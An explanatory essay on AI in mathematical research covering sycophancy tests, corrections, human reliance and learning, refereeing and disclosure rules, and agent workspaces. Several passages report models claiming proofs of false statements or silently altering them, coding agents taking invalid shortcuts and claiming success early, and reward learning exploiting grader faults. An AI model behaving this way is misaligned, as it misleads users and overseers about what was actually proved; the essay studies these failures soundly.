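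Some other models still claim to prove false statements or silently change them. A model earns 3 points for calling the statement false, 2 for admitting that it failed to prove the statement or changed it, 1 for silently changing it and 0 for claiming to prove it. A model that always admitted failure would score 66.7%. In October, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 80.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 77.8%, but Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 58.0% and Gemini 4 Argon scored 39.8%. Gemini could score that low only if it often claimed a proof or silently changed the statement.

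These results are not directly comparable with BrokenMath's. An instruction to *try* to prove the claim makes it easier for the model to admit failure than "Show that" does. The test also has no second message. Dekoninck and colleagues list interactive work among the things they do not measure, so we cannot tell from GPT-6 Astra's perfect record how the model would respond if the user said the conjecture was well known and asked it to look again.

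### What remains after the conversation

A model can use a correction while the text remains in its context window, but the correction doesn't change the model itself. A user who explains that 0 counts as a natural number in Lean will have to explain it again in a new conversation unless someone stores the correction, either in text that the model reads later or in the model's weights through further training.

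The simplest way to store corrections is in a file of notes. For example, an assistant adds "natural numbers include 0 in Lean" to the file and reads it at the start of each session. A note can apply to any problem in the project, but only if the session loads it and the model follows it. A wrong note does harm in all of these sessions. If a user wrongly tells the assistant to assume that certain weights are whole numbers, and it records this as a convention, every later result may depend on the error without anyone noticing. Deleting the note stops the error from spreading but does not fix the results that already depend on it.

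Whether a model accepts a claim may also depend on where the claim appears to come from. In tests by Ma and colleagues, all four models accepted the same evidence more often when it was presented as a reference note than as the user's opinion, with a difference of 24 points for Gemma on AQuA. Petrov and colleagues made false theorems look like the model's own work from earlier in the conversation. This largely didn't affect GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B, but weaker models offered proofs of the false theorems more often, by up to 15.6 points. If a file mixes the user's corrections with the model's own conclusions, the model could therefore be more likely to accept an error in it than when the error was first made. It would help to record who made each correction and why.

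A library of lemmas stores narrower, more reliable information. In MathCoPilot, the research assistant with the editable proof plan, Zhang and colleagues gave each user a personal library that accepts only results whose Lean code compiles. Each entry contains the code, the informal proof and a record of how they correspond. When Mathlib changes, the system rechecks every entry and reports any that no longer work. A lemma applies exactly where its assumptions hold, so the library makes old results available but doesn't make the model better at finding new ones.

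Lean keeps false lemmas out of such a library, but a true lemma with a misleading summary can still get in, and the assistant might later retrieve it for the wrong purpose. Libraries that rely on an AI reviewer instead of Lean are more likely to contain false lemmas. The Danus run mentioned earlier produced 3,157 approved lemmas. If 1% of them were false (an invented rate), about 32 would be false, and a proof that used 20 lemmas at random would have an 18% chance of using at least one of those. A library can record which results depend on which, so users who find a false lemma can trace the results that rely on it.

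### Training on corrections

Developers can build corrections into the model itself by collecting mistakes with their repairs and fine-tuning the model to produce the repairs. Most collections of formal proofs contain only finished, correct ones, so they give models few examples of how people fix a broken proof. *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback* (2026) provides a dataset that pairs faulty Lean proofs and their error messages with corrected versions. A model can learn from it to repair a proof, or to explain in ordinary language what went wrong and how to fix it. Training on written explanations gives the model more information than a mark of right or wrong would.

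A model can apply what it learns this way to new problems. Dekoninck and colleagues trained a very small model on a larger one's answers to almost 6,000 questions from older research papers. On newer papers, its score rose by 2.8 points on questions with a final answer and by 10.6 points on true-or-false questions.

But a model may learn a broader lesson than its developers intended. Ma and colleagues trained their four models on pairs of replies in which the better one kept a right answer under pressure. This lowered capitulation in 12 of 16 combinations of model and test set, but it also lowered uptake in nine of those 12. On AQuA, Llama 3.1's capitulation fell by 25.9 points, while its uptake fell by 18.3 points for reference notes and by 53.2 points for the user's own explanations. The training seems to have taught it to discount what the user says more than to judge the objection. Qwen3,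 which had rarely capitulated before the training, capitulated more afterward on all four test sets.

Teaching both lessons together worked better but still failed to improve both rates in 7 of the 16 combinations. Ma and colleagues found that giving in to pressure and accepting evidence involve many of the same internal components, which may be why changing only one is difficult. The two might be easier to separate in larger models.

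With reinforcement learning, the model no longer receives the correction, only a reward for each attempt. The model can learn methods that nobody wrote down, such as checking a small case before starting a proof, which can help with many kinds of problem. But it also learns any faults in the grading. If a checker accepts a certain kind of bad argument, training on thousands of problems will make that kind of argument more common. Human graders have their own fault, the preference for agreement mentioned earlier.

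A wrong correction is hardest to undo once a model has been trained on it. No one can delete it like a line in a file, it affects every user of that model, and it may show up in problems that look nothing like the original one. Developers therefore have good reason not to train on what users say in conversations, at least without checking it first. A novice like ours objects more often to right answers than to wrong ones, and with $a=0.8$, about 86% of those objections would be invalid.

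### Corrections from people and from checkers

Automatic feedback helps a model repair formal work. In *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (2026), models wrote proofs about whether programs are equivalent, then received error reports from an automatic verifier. Across 1,000 evaluations, the share of correct proofs rose from 56.4% to 79.7%. The reports were most useful when a proof had the right form and reached the right conclusion but contained an invalid step. The models repaired 125 of these 159 proofs. Some of the gain may come from the extra attempts alone, since the lower figure counts only the first response. Invalid steps remained the most common problem, in 127 of the 203 cases without an accepted proof.

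Feedback is more useful when it includes an explanation than when it only marks an answer wrong. Jiang and colleagues compared the two on AIME problems. After ten rounds, Llama 4 Maverick had solved 73.3% of the problems with detailed explanations, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. Llama 4 Scout gained 33.3 points from the explanations. This experiment comes closest to comparing an answer checker with a teacher, but the teacher was a model with access to the solutions. A human expert working on an open problem has no solution to consult, though they may know why a similar approach failed.

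Little direct evidence compares human corrections with automatic ones. A fair experiment would start with the same set of failed proofs and give the model either an expert's comments, error messages from the proof checker Lean, both, or just another attempt. It would also have to count the expert's time, because the checker can respond thousands of times in the hour it takes a mathematician to read one proof.

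It is also not possible to say how much of the recent progress comes from automatic checks and how much from human judgement. The best-documented gains come from automatic checks. Rewarding correct final answers produced the rise in competition scores described earlier, and the Lean proofs of 2026 depended on a program that could reject every faulty draft. Human judgement is used less, but at points where it affects everything that follows. The verifier that graded DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs was trained on experts' scores, and then graded far more proofs than the experts could have. In that case, counting the corrections that came from people would greatly understate their influence, and measuring it would require a test that removed the experts' scores.

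The two kinds of feedback also correct different errors. Lean can detect a step that does not follow from the one before, but it cannot detect that the question left out a condition, because nothing in the formal statement is wrong. This was the case with the two geometry conjectures that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra answered correctly as written. Only someone who knows what the question was for can correct such an omission.

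## When people trust a model's mathematics, and who answers for it

A user can only correct a model's mistake if they suspect it. *Appropriate reliance* means accepting a model's answers when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong. Users can fail at this through overreliance, which is accepting wrong answers, or by rejecting right ones.

A user can trust a model more without relying on it better. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model is right 70% of the time, and a user accepts 60% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. Of the answers the user accepts, $0.42/(0.42+0.06)$, or about 88%, are right. Now suppose a more persuasive interface raises both acceptance rates by 30 points, to 90% and 50%. The user accepts more right answers, but only about 81% of the accepted answers are right. In a proof, the extra wrong answers usually do more harm than the extra right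 ones do good, because one false lemma can invalidate everything that depends on it. An explanation or a confidence statement improves reliance only if it widens the gap between the two acceptance rates.

### When explanations help people judge

Explanations do not always help people tell an AI's right advice from its wrong advice. Before chatbots were common, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, had people classify reviews and answer law-school admission questions with advice from an AI system. Explanations made people more likely to take the advice whether it was right or wrong. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) had people solve mazes with help from a simulated AI. There, explanations did reduce overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's route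 much easier to check.

The closest evidence from mathematics is the experiment by Zhou and colleagues described earlier, in which students found more faulty steps when a solution was shown as a graph than when the same content was in plain text. The graph probably helped by making each step easier to check. But nearly all the solutions were flawed, so the study provides little evidence about whether students also accepted correct ones.

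Readers who cannot check an answer have to judge it by how it sounds. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well people do this. They recruited 301 people in the United States and showed each one 40 answers from one of three now-obsolete models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o). The questions were trivia or multiple-choice questions from many subjects, and most participants had no expertise in them. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities it gave to possible answers and did not show to participants.

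The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.78. The participants, who read the models' ordinary explanations, scored about 0.59 to 0.60, only slightly better than chance. They also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions.

In a second experiment, the explanations varied in length and opened with a phrase such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". Expressions of doubt lowered people's confidence. Longer explanations raised it without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and the phrase about confidence.

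Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because they had no better answer to replace a doubtful one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, people gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to the same questions were right 39% of the time. A mathematician who learns that a lemma is doubtful is better off, because they can check it.

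Matching a model's wording to its internal confidence may be harder in mathematics. The models in this study chose their answers without first writing out any reasoning. Damani and colleagues found that after a model has reasoned its way to an answer, the probability it gives to that answer can be nearly uninformative. An honest "I am not sure" would then have to come from another source, such as a model trained to state its confidence accurately.

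### Practice with a chatbot, then an exam without it

Reliance can also affect whether people learn the skills they need to check a model. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested this with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised and then took a closed-book exam on very similar problems.

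The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three groups for the practice period. The first group had only their notes and textbook. The second also had a chat interface to GPT-4, much like ChatGPT. The third had a tutor built on the same model and instructed to give hints without revealing the answer. The tutor's prompt also contained the correct solution and teachers' notes on common mistakes. The table gives average scores out of 100. The scores for the second and third groups are the first group's average plus the estimated effect for each group.

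| Help during practice | Practice | Exam without help |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook only | 28 | 32 |
| Unrestricted chatbot | 42 | 27 |
| Tutor that gave hints | 65 | 32 |

The chatbot raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. The tutor raised practice scores by 127% and made no detectable difference to exam scores. Yet students with the chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those with the tutor thought they had done significantly better on the exam.

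Bastani and colleagues also asked the chatbot for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times, and it was right only 51% of the time. They estimate that having the chatbot raised practice scores by about 36 points on problems it never got wrong. Their estimates also imply that it lowered scores by about 9 points on problems where it always made a logical error. The second figure is rough because it comes from extending a straight-line fit, but it suggests that many students accepted the chatbot's errors even with their textbooks open.

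Those errors do not seem to explain the exam results, because the chatbot's logical errors on a practice problem made little difference to how its users did on the matching exam problem. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students mainly used the chatbot as a "crutch" and skipped the work that would have taught them the method. The experiment can't show which of the tutor's features prevented the harm, because the tutor both withheld answers and had the right solution. AI help can also improve learning. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024), a study with 274 participants, those who got ChatGPT's hints had learning gains of 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who got no help.

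None of this is direct evidence of how experts fare. A number theorist who asks an assistant to prove a routine lemma already knows how to prove such lemmas and won't be tested on them afterwards. An expert is also more likely to notice when the answer is wrong. The experiment tested students within the same session, so it can't show whether skills decline over years of use.

The findings are more relevant to doctoral students, who are still learning to judge proofs. In *How AI is changing the nature of mathematical research* (2026), a group of machine learning theorists estimate from their own work that AI-generated proofs are correct perhaps three-quarters of the time. They worry that students who simply ask AI for proofs will not gain the experience to recognise the incorrect ones, and suggest that junior researchers write papers without AI even when using it would be faster.

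### Polished pages and the cost of refereeing

Experts have a different weakness. *AI co-mathematician*, Google DeepMind's paper on its own research assistant, reports that mathematicians tend to assume that a well-typeset document is rigorous. This used to be sensible, because people who took the time to typeset formulas, settle the notation and write an introduction had usually worked through the proof too. But language models produce polished typesetting whether or not the argument is right.

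Suppose that 90% of sound manuscripts once looked professional, and 30% of unsound ones did. A professional look then tripled the odds that a manuscript was sound. If every manuscript looks professional, the look no longer changes those odds. The DeepMind developers try to counter the impression that a professional look gives by presenting the output as a "working document" with notes in the margin, though they think better designs are possible.

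William Kretschmer, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, served on the programme committee of SODA 2027, a leading conference on algorithms. His *On AI Disclosures* (2026) reports that the conference received about 50% more submissions than expected. Of the 42 papers he had to review, at least 12 were low-quality and relied heavily on AI. Half of these were easy to spot. The others were harder, and one received good scores from experts who had read the polished opening pages and had not noticed that the later proofs were empty. SODA's rules let the committee decide whether to read beyond the first ten pages, so a paper like this can get through much of the review process.

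Another submission came from people who admitted that they had never read it. A model had written the whole paper, and they planned to use the referees' comments to train the model further. This is one reviewer's account of one batch of papers, and other committee members may have had a different experience. But the incentive to submit unread papers is general. When a paper took months to write, few people would write one just to see whether it was accepted. Now, according to *AI co-mathematician*, a system can generate a 20-page proof attempt in minutes, while an expert may take days to verify it. If generation takes 15 minutes and refereeing takes two eight-hour days, each hour of generation creates 64 hours of work for referees, most of whom are volunteers.

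One way to restore the balance is to have authors do more of the checking. *How AI is changing the nature of mathematical research* suggests automated correctness checks, including formal verification, so that referees can concentrate on whether a result is interesting. A Lean proof of the main theorem would spare referees a lot of work, though someone would still have to check the formal statement and read the written argument.

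AI tools could also review papers, but some journals do not let referees use them. Under the London Mathematical Society's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) policy, it is misconduct for a referee or editor to upload a manuscript to an AI tool for review. The rule presumably protects unpublished work, but it adds to the imbalance between authors and referees, because authors may use AI to construct their proofs. Authors could run AI checks themselves before they submit.

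### Who answers for an error

The main mathematical societies agree that a model cannot be an author. The American Mathematical Society's *Use of Artificial Intelligence* adopts a 2023 statement by the Committee on Publication Ethics, which rules out AI authorship because AI tools cannot take responsibility for the work. The London Mathematical Society has the same rule and holds the named authors fully responsible for the content. Since updating its policy in November 2025, the society has also told authors to declare any use of AI, whether for ideas, calculations, proofs or language, and to name the tool and describe what it did.

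In June 2026, the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) recommended similar standards for the whole field. It says that papers should include a section on the tools used, and that only the human authors are responsible for the correctness of the results and the accuracy of the citations. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed the declaration and more than 4,400 people have signed it, but journals do not have to follow it.

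arXiv, the site where most mathematicians post papers before peer review, has a penalty. Authors whose submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a model's output face a one-year ban, according to the wording reproduced by FlowingData (2026). After that, a peer-reviewed venue must accept their papers before arXiv will take them. Tay, a librarian, notes that the chair of arXiv's computer science section announced this in a thread on X and not on a formal arXiv page. The evidence could be a reference to a paper that does not exist or, as CERN Courier (2026) describes, a leftover instruction from the model to fill in the real numbers.

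Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Enforcement is also difficult in mathematics because careful authors make mistakes too, so a false lemma does not prove that nobody checked the paper. arXiv can therefore catch people who leave a chatbot's remarks in the text, but not those who submit a clean-looking proof they never read.

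All these rules assume that someone can vouch for the argument. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), a set of recommendations to AI companies informed by more than 600 replies from mathematicians, also covers proofs that nobody understands yet. For these, AGMAI recommends that the company find and cite related work, have a model write the proof up in the style of a normal paper, and formalise it as far as possible. The company should also publish the model's name, the prompts, the time taken, the estimated cost, and how many problems of comparable difficulty its models failed to solve. AGMAI also wants companies to fund efforts to understand the proofs, but to let mathematicians direct them.

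The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, released two months later, was such a case, but Lean had checked it, so nobody had to take an author's word for it. For a proof like this, a person still has to answer for what Lean does not check, such as whether earlier mathematicians get proper credit and whether a written explanation is accurate.

### Disputes over disclosure

Disclosure is becoming more common, but many papers still have no statement. The share of math preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April to 25% in August (Abrishami, 2026, *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*). In August, 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution. Jin and colleagues' survey put the share with a substantive mathematical contribution at 14% that month, so the estimate depends heavily on what counts as substantial.

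For *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026) read all 152 new papers from one week in September in two areas of mathematics. In 34.9% of them, the authors reported that AI had contributed to the mathematics. In another 5.3% they reported only other uses, such as language editing, in 3.9% they stated that they had used no AI, and 55.9% had no statement. Readers can't tell whether AI was used in that last group, so De Bie wants authors who did not use it to say so too. He wrote to every paper's authors. By the time he published his count, he had received 33 replies, and some authors had refused to name the model they used.

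Journal rules on AI use don't guarantee honest disclosure. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026) describes a study of more than 75,000 papers from all fields. Only 76 disclosed the use of AI writing tools, although 70% of journals had clear rules. The researchers suggest that authors don't disclose AI use because they fear stigma. The Scientist's *AI policies fail to reduce undisclosed AI use* reports that journals with and without AI policies had similar shares of papers with suspected AI text. These studies looked at writing, and detecting AI prose doesn't show whether a person or a model found a proof.

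SODA asked authors to disclose their use of AI, but those who broke the rule were rarely punished, and only a few of those who followed it gave enough detail to be useful. Kretschmer partly blames vague rules for this failure, and he still thinks journals and conferences should require detailed disclosure. According to De Bie, Springer plans to require AI statements for all new submissions by the end of 2026. Its rule could have the same problem if a general sentence is enough to comply.

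There is less agreement on what a good statement contains. In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Guo (2026) recommends that authors report what the tools did, such as searching for counterexamples or repairing a proof, and normally leave out the product's name. De Bie wants the name of the model and the theorem or lemma it worked on. The lemma is probably the most useful detail for a referee. A general remark that AI helped may make a referee trust the whole paper less, including the parts that are right. A referee who reads that a model proved Lemma 4 and that no author has checked it line by line knows where to start.

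Guo proposes giving credit only for what standard AI tools could not reproduce, such as choosing the problem or making a decisive observation. Anything the tools could reproduce would earn no credit, even if a person did it by hand. This would stop authors from gaining credit by hiding their use of AI. However, standard tools improve so quickly that a lemma might earn credit when the author proves it and none by the time a committee reads the paper. Evaluators would have to choose a date for the comparison and guess what the tools could have done at that time.

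Some mathematicians want to go further and keep AI away from certain problems. András Juhász of the University of Oxford argues against this in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026). He compares such a restriction to cancer researchers turning down a quick cure because they value running experiments, and asks what public benefit would justify the delay. This is a good argument against bans but not against disclosure, since mathematicians can use AI freely and still tell readers where they did.

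## How the work is divided in a shared workspace

An author can tell a referee which lemma a model proved only if someone kept track during the work. That is hard in a chat window, where ideas, failed attempts and finished proofs are mixed together. Some research groups have therefore built shared workspaces, in which a person and several AI agents keep a project's plan, drafts and code in one place. The builders of such a workspace have to decide which parts of the work to leave to the person.

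### A project in the AI co-mathematician

Google DeepMind described its AI co-mathematician in May 2026 and has given a small number of mathematicians access to it. It runs on standard Gemini models with no extra training. The user talks to a *project coordinator*, an agent that passes work to other agents. These agents share files and send each other messages, which the user can read but normally doesn't need to.

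*AI co-mathematician* explains the design through an example project on the *moving sofa problem*, which asks for the largest flat shape that can get round a right-angled corner in a corridor of width 1. In this variant, the shape must be able to turn both left and right. Finding such a shape gives a lower bound on the largest possible area. The user wants to prove an upper bound, meaning that no shape above a certain area can make both turns.

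The user uploads a recent paper and asks for upper bounds on the variants it discusses. The coordinator replies that the classic problem is solved but two variants are open, and asks which of them the user means. It also asks whether the user hopes to prove that a known shape is the best possible or would be happy with any new upper bound. It then drafts a research question and a list of goals. The agents begin work only after the user has corrected and approved the wording.

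Each goal gets its own *workstream*, with an agent in charge. One workstream searches the literature for the methods behind earlier upper bounds. Another designs a program that could prove a new bound, has a Gemini model prove that the design is rigorous, and then has a coding agent write and test the program. A third runs the program on many machines at once, so it must wait until the program is ready.

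The program works by *branch and bound*. It divides the possibilities into pieces and calculates a ceiling on the area for each piece. If the ceiling is below the bound the user hopes to prove, the program discards the piece. Otherwise, it divides the piece again. The proof is complete when no pieces remain. The method can fail if the program discards too few pieces. For example, if each division produces eight pieces and the program can discard only four, the number of pieces quadruples every round and passes a million after ten rounds.

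In the example, the search grows out of control. The coding agent cannot mark its program as finished until the tests pass and an AI reviewer accepts it, because agents often take invalid shortcuts on hard problems and claim success too early. The reviewer keeps rejecting the program, so the workstream stops. The failed program stays in the shared files, where the user and the other agents can learn from it. The coordinator tells the user that the search is too slow, links to the details and asks for a better way to discard pieces. The user suggests one based on topology and asks for new workstreams on other methods while the current one continues.

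Every workstream produces a typeset working paper that gives the result and describes how the agents reached it. Margin notes give the sources of particular claims. In the sofa project, a reader could learn from these notes that the rule for discarding pieces came from the user and that the figure 2.2195 came from a particular paper. Highlighting and further notes mark passages where the reviewers kept objecting, so the user knows where to look first.

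A referee could use these notes to find out who proved what, provided the notes are accurate. The same models write both the proofs and the notes, and the developers do not report how often a note gives the wrong source. The agents may also work for many hours without human input and run into unexpected difficulties. The developers consider current models far worse than people at deciding what to do in those cases.

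### Marc Lackenby and the Kourovka Notebook

Marc Lackenby used the system on a question from the Kourovka Notebook, a collection of open problems in group theory. A *presentation* describes a group by a list of symbols and a list of relations that they must satisfy. For example,

$$\langle a \mid a^2=1\rangle \qquad\text{and}\qquad \langle a \mid a^4=1,\ a^6=1\rangle$$

both describe the group with two elements, since $a^4=1$ and $a^6=1$ together force $a^2=1$. A presentation of a finite group is *just finite* if removing any one relation makes the group infinite. The presentation on the left is just finite, because without its only relation the powers of $a$ never repeat. The one on the right is not, because removing either relation leaves a finite group, with six or four elements. Problem 21.10 asks whether every finite group has at least one just finite presentation.

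Lackenby typed in the problem. The system confirmed its meaning and started two workstreams, one to prove the statement and one to disprove it. According to the agents' records, a coding agent looked for presentations that fail to be just finite and found two, and the agent in charge worked out a general way to produce more. That agent recognised that this did not disprove the statement, because a group with one such presentation may have another that is just finite, as the two-element group does. It was ready to stop there and offer a sharper conjecture, but an AI reviewer noticed a method that might prove the original statement. The agents switched to that method and wrote up a proof.

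The system marked this proof as incorrect because a reviewer had found a flaw. Lackenby read it anyway and found what he called a "really, really clever proof strategy". When he read the reviewer's objection, he thought, "Hang on a second, I know how to fill that gap." He told the system how, and it wrote a complete and correct proof that every finite group has a just finite presentation. Lackenby then downloaded the paper, generalised the result, added examples and uploaded it for another review. He fixed the two minor problems that this review found.

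A system that showed its user only approved proofs would have hidden this draft. The reviewer was right to reject the flawed proof, but the draft was still the most valuable thing the system had produced. Its value depended on a reader who could tell a repairable gap from a hopeless one. Lackenby thinks the system works best for users who know the area. He does not see this as a drawback, because he would see little point in having it solve problems he knows nothing about.

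However, Lackenby knew the tool unusually well. The paper's acknowledgements thank him for advice on its workflow and interface. The case also doesn't show whether the system needed his help, because nobody ran it again without him.

### Two more users, and the ones who were less satisfied

Gergely Bérczi brought several conjectures about the coefficients of a certain expansion. They predicted that the coefficients $c_k$ are positive and *log-concave*, which means that

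$$c_k^2\ge c_{k-1}c_{k+1}.$$

Bérczi wrote a short briefing with the background, the known methods and a hint from his earlier experiments with AlphaEvolve. In one workstream, calculations showed that a conjecture was false for $n=1$ and $n=2$ but seemed to hold for larger $n$, so the agents corrected the statement and looked for a new proof. The system produced proofs of two conjectures, but people were still checking the proofs in detail when the paper appeared. A note in the margin alerted Bérczi to a key insight, and he asked about it in the chat. This is the clearest sign that the margin notes can help a reader, though it is one user's account of one note.

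Semon Rezchikov asked the system about a technical problem from his research on Hamiltonian systems, which describe motion without friction, and it answered with a short lemma that held up under careful checking. It also helped him give up on another idea sooner. "I could have easily spent a week dreaming about what was there," he said, "but instead I just moved on." That saves a week if the idea fails. But if the idea is good and the agents just couldn't make it work, the user has given it up by mistake, and the record of the attempt will discourage the next person too. A useful record of a failure should therefore include the counterexample or the step that broke down.

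DeepMind chose these three cases and acknowledges in its paper that other users found the system less effective for their work. It does not give the number of users in either group, so the cases show what the tool can do for an expert when it works well, but not how often that happens. Bérczi expects mathematicians to differ widely in how they use such models, which he says is "not trivial".

### Editing the plan in MathCoPilot

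MathCoPilot, which appeared in July 2026, gives the user more frequent control. An agent suggests several strategies for a theorem, and the user edits, merges or discards them before choosing one. Zhang and colleagues leave this choice to the mathematician because it depends most on mathematical taste. The system turns the chosen strategy into the editable plan described earlier, in which each box is a step with a matching line of Lean. The user can click a box to have an agent prove that step. If the step is too hard, the user can treat it as a new theorem, with its own strategies and smaller plan. Once every step has a proof, another agent joins the proofs into a single text.

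Zhang and colleagues tried this on 12 problems that GPT-5.4 had failed to prove in Lean. The system proved nine in its first pass and a tenth after breaking its difficult steps into smaller ones. The tenth problem concerned an integral $I(x)$ for large $x$. The expected answer was

$$I(x)\sim-\frac{0.10\,e^{3.98x}}{x},$$

where $\sim$ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1. All six earlier attempts, by three different models, had left a gap in the Lean proof. Some had noticed that the target itself was doubtful. The number 3.98 is rounded, and the true value is about 3.9807. The difference looks harmless, but the ratio of the two sides contains a factor of about $e^{0.0007x}$, which grows without limit. At $x=1000$ the rounded formula is already too small by a factor of about two. MathCoPilot proved the formula with the exact constants, then proved separately that they are close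 to 0.10 and 3.98.

This was the right correction, but the system proved a different theorem from the one in the question, and the user should approve that change. The change is easier to notice when the plan has a separate box for the rounding.

The experiment shows that splitting a proof into small steps helps, but it provides little evidence about working with a person. Zhang and colleagues do not describe what a mathematician contributed to the ten proofs. They also chose problems that GPT-5.4 had already failed to solve, so a fresh attempt by any system would probably have solved a few. They leave controlled studies with users for future work.

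### When people did the easy steps

An older project provides a more detailed record of who did what. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Mathematician as a Partner in Advancing Mathematical Discovery*, studied an elastic solid that contains a regular array of tiny pockets of fluid. When the pockets are very small, the solid should behave almost like a uniform material. The task was to find the equation for that uniform material and to prove how close the two are. If $\varepsilon$ is the size of one cell of the array, $u_\varepsilon$ the true displacement of the solid and $u_{\lim}$ the displacement of the uniform material, the result is

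$$\|u_\varepsilon-u_{\lim}\|_{H^1}\le C\varepsilon^{1/2}.$$

The left side measures the difference between the displacements and between their rates of change. Because of the square root, making the cells a hundred times smaller reduces the bound only by a factor of ten.

Their system, AIM, had made progress on the problem alone but left a substantial gap. The researchers therefore split the problem into six parts.

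| Part | Difficulty | Who did it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate the equations by scale | Easy | Researchers |
| Set up the problem for one cell and derive the limit equation | Medium | Researchers |
| Show that the limit equation has exactly one solution | Hard | AIM, with details refined by researchers |
| Prove a basic property of the equation (ellipticity) | Medium | AIM, almost completely |
| Bound the error | Hard | AIM's approach, adjusted by researchers |
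| Show that the solution for one cell is smooth enough | Hard | AIM, with guidance |

The researchers assigned the difficulty ratings themselves. AIM did much of the work on all three hard parts and failed at the easy one, a long but routine calculation. It also set up the problem for one cell wrongly by requiring the elastic part to keep its volume, a condition that applies only to the fluid. So giving the assistant only the parts that look easy may be a bad way to divide the work.

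The smoothness result began with an error. AIM had written a convincing bound that relied on an unproved property of the cell problem. A researcher noticed this, thought the property was probably true, and asked AIM to prove it, but AIM failed. The researcher then suggested three theories without knowing whether any would help, and AIM succeeded with one of them, Schauder theory. Liu and colleagues write in their overview that they supplied only definitions of these theories. However, the prompts they print later also contain several lemmas and parts of their derivations, so the human contribution to this step was larger than the overview suggests.

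Liu and colleagues sort the ways they worked with AIM into five modes:

- *Direct prompting*: the person names a theorem, outlines a method or corrects a detail.
- *Theory-coordinated application*: the person supplies connected definitions and lemmas from one theory, and the system derives the result from them.
- *Interactive iterative refinement*: the person finds the errors in a draft, keeps the sound parts and asks for another version.
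- *Applicability boundary and exclusion domain*: the person does the tasks that the system does badly.
- *Auxiliary optimization strategies*: the person runs several attempts and keeps the best, states the expected conclusion in advance, or uses different models for different tasks.

Stating the conclusion in advance made AIM faster and more reliable here because the expected bound was correct. Doing this is riskier when the conclusion is a guess. The BrokenMath results showed that models often produce a proof of whatever they are asked to prove.

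AIM used o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which are long out of date. A current model could probably do the routine calculation, so the list of modes should stay relevant longer than the list of things AIM could not do.

### Who does what in the three systems

| Task | AI co-mathematician | MathCoPilot | AIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the problem | User, with help on the wording | User | Researchers |
| Propose a strategy | Agents, with the user's help when stuck | Agents suggest several and the user picks one | Both |
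| Fill in steps | Mostly agents | Agents, one box at a time | Mostly AIM on the hard parts, researchers on the rest |
| Check | AI reviewers, then the user | Lean, with the user following the plan | AI verifiers, then researchers |
| Write up | Agents, then the user | Agents | Researchers, from AIM's proofs and their own |

People choose the problem in all three systems, but it is harder to say who supplies the strategy. Lackenby's proof used an AI reviewer's idea and his own repair, and AIM found an approach to the error bound that its users then had to adjust.

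The systems differ in how often they need user input. In the AI co-mathematician, the user approves the goals and can then leave the agents to work for hours. MathCoPilot asks the user to choose the strategy and lets them intervene at every step, which makes mistakes easier to catch but takes more attention. AIM's users read and corrected successive drafts. None of the three papers compares the time people spent with the time they would have needed without AI, so it is unclear which arrangement makes the best use of a mathematician's time.

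### What people should keep doing

The designers of the AI co-mathematician justify their focus on the user by citing a 1994 essay by the mathematician William Thurston, who argued that mathematics is a social enterprise that aims to advance human understanding, not merely to generate formal proofs. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, applies much the same view to this year's results. He calls theorems and proofs the "residue" of mathematical work and human understanding its product. On this view, most of the work remained to be done after the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

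Writing for Proofs and Prompts, András Juhász argues against reserving certain problems for people. He says the purpose of mathematics is to advance public knowledge and understanding, whoever makes the discovery, not to give researchers a rewarding journey. If solving these problems has no value for the public, he argues, it is hard to explain why anyone should pay for the research, and if it does, excluding AI delays a public benefit. He compares the wish to protect the old way of working to a coachman who insists, when the first cars arrive, that the real point of travel is the scenery. He also expects solved problems to lead to deeper questions, as they always have.

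Juhász and Thurston disagree less than this suggests, because both count understanding as part of the goal. Thurston's view allows for people to gain understanding by studying a proof that a machine found, and Juhász's argument assumes that they can, since he has in mind proofs that people can read and check. His argument is weaker for a proof that exists only as millions of lines of code. Even then, knowing that a conjecture is true can be useful. Many published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, for example, and any correct proof of it would establish them too. But when little else depends on a conjecture, other mathematicians mostly want the method of proof, which they cannot use if nobody understands it.

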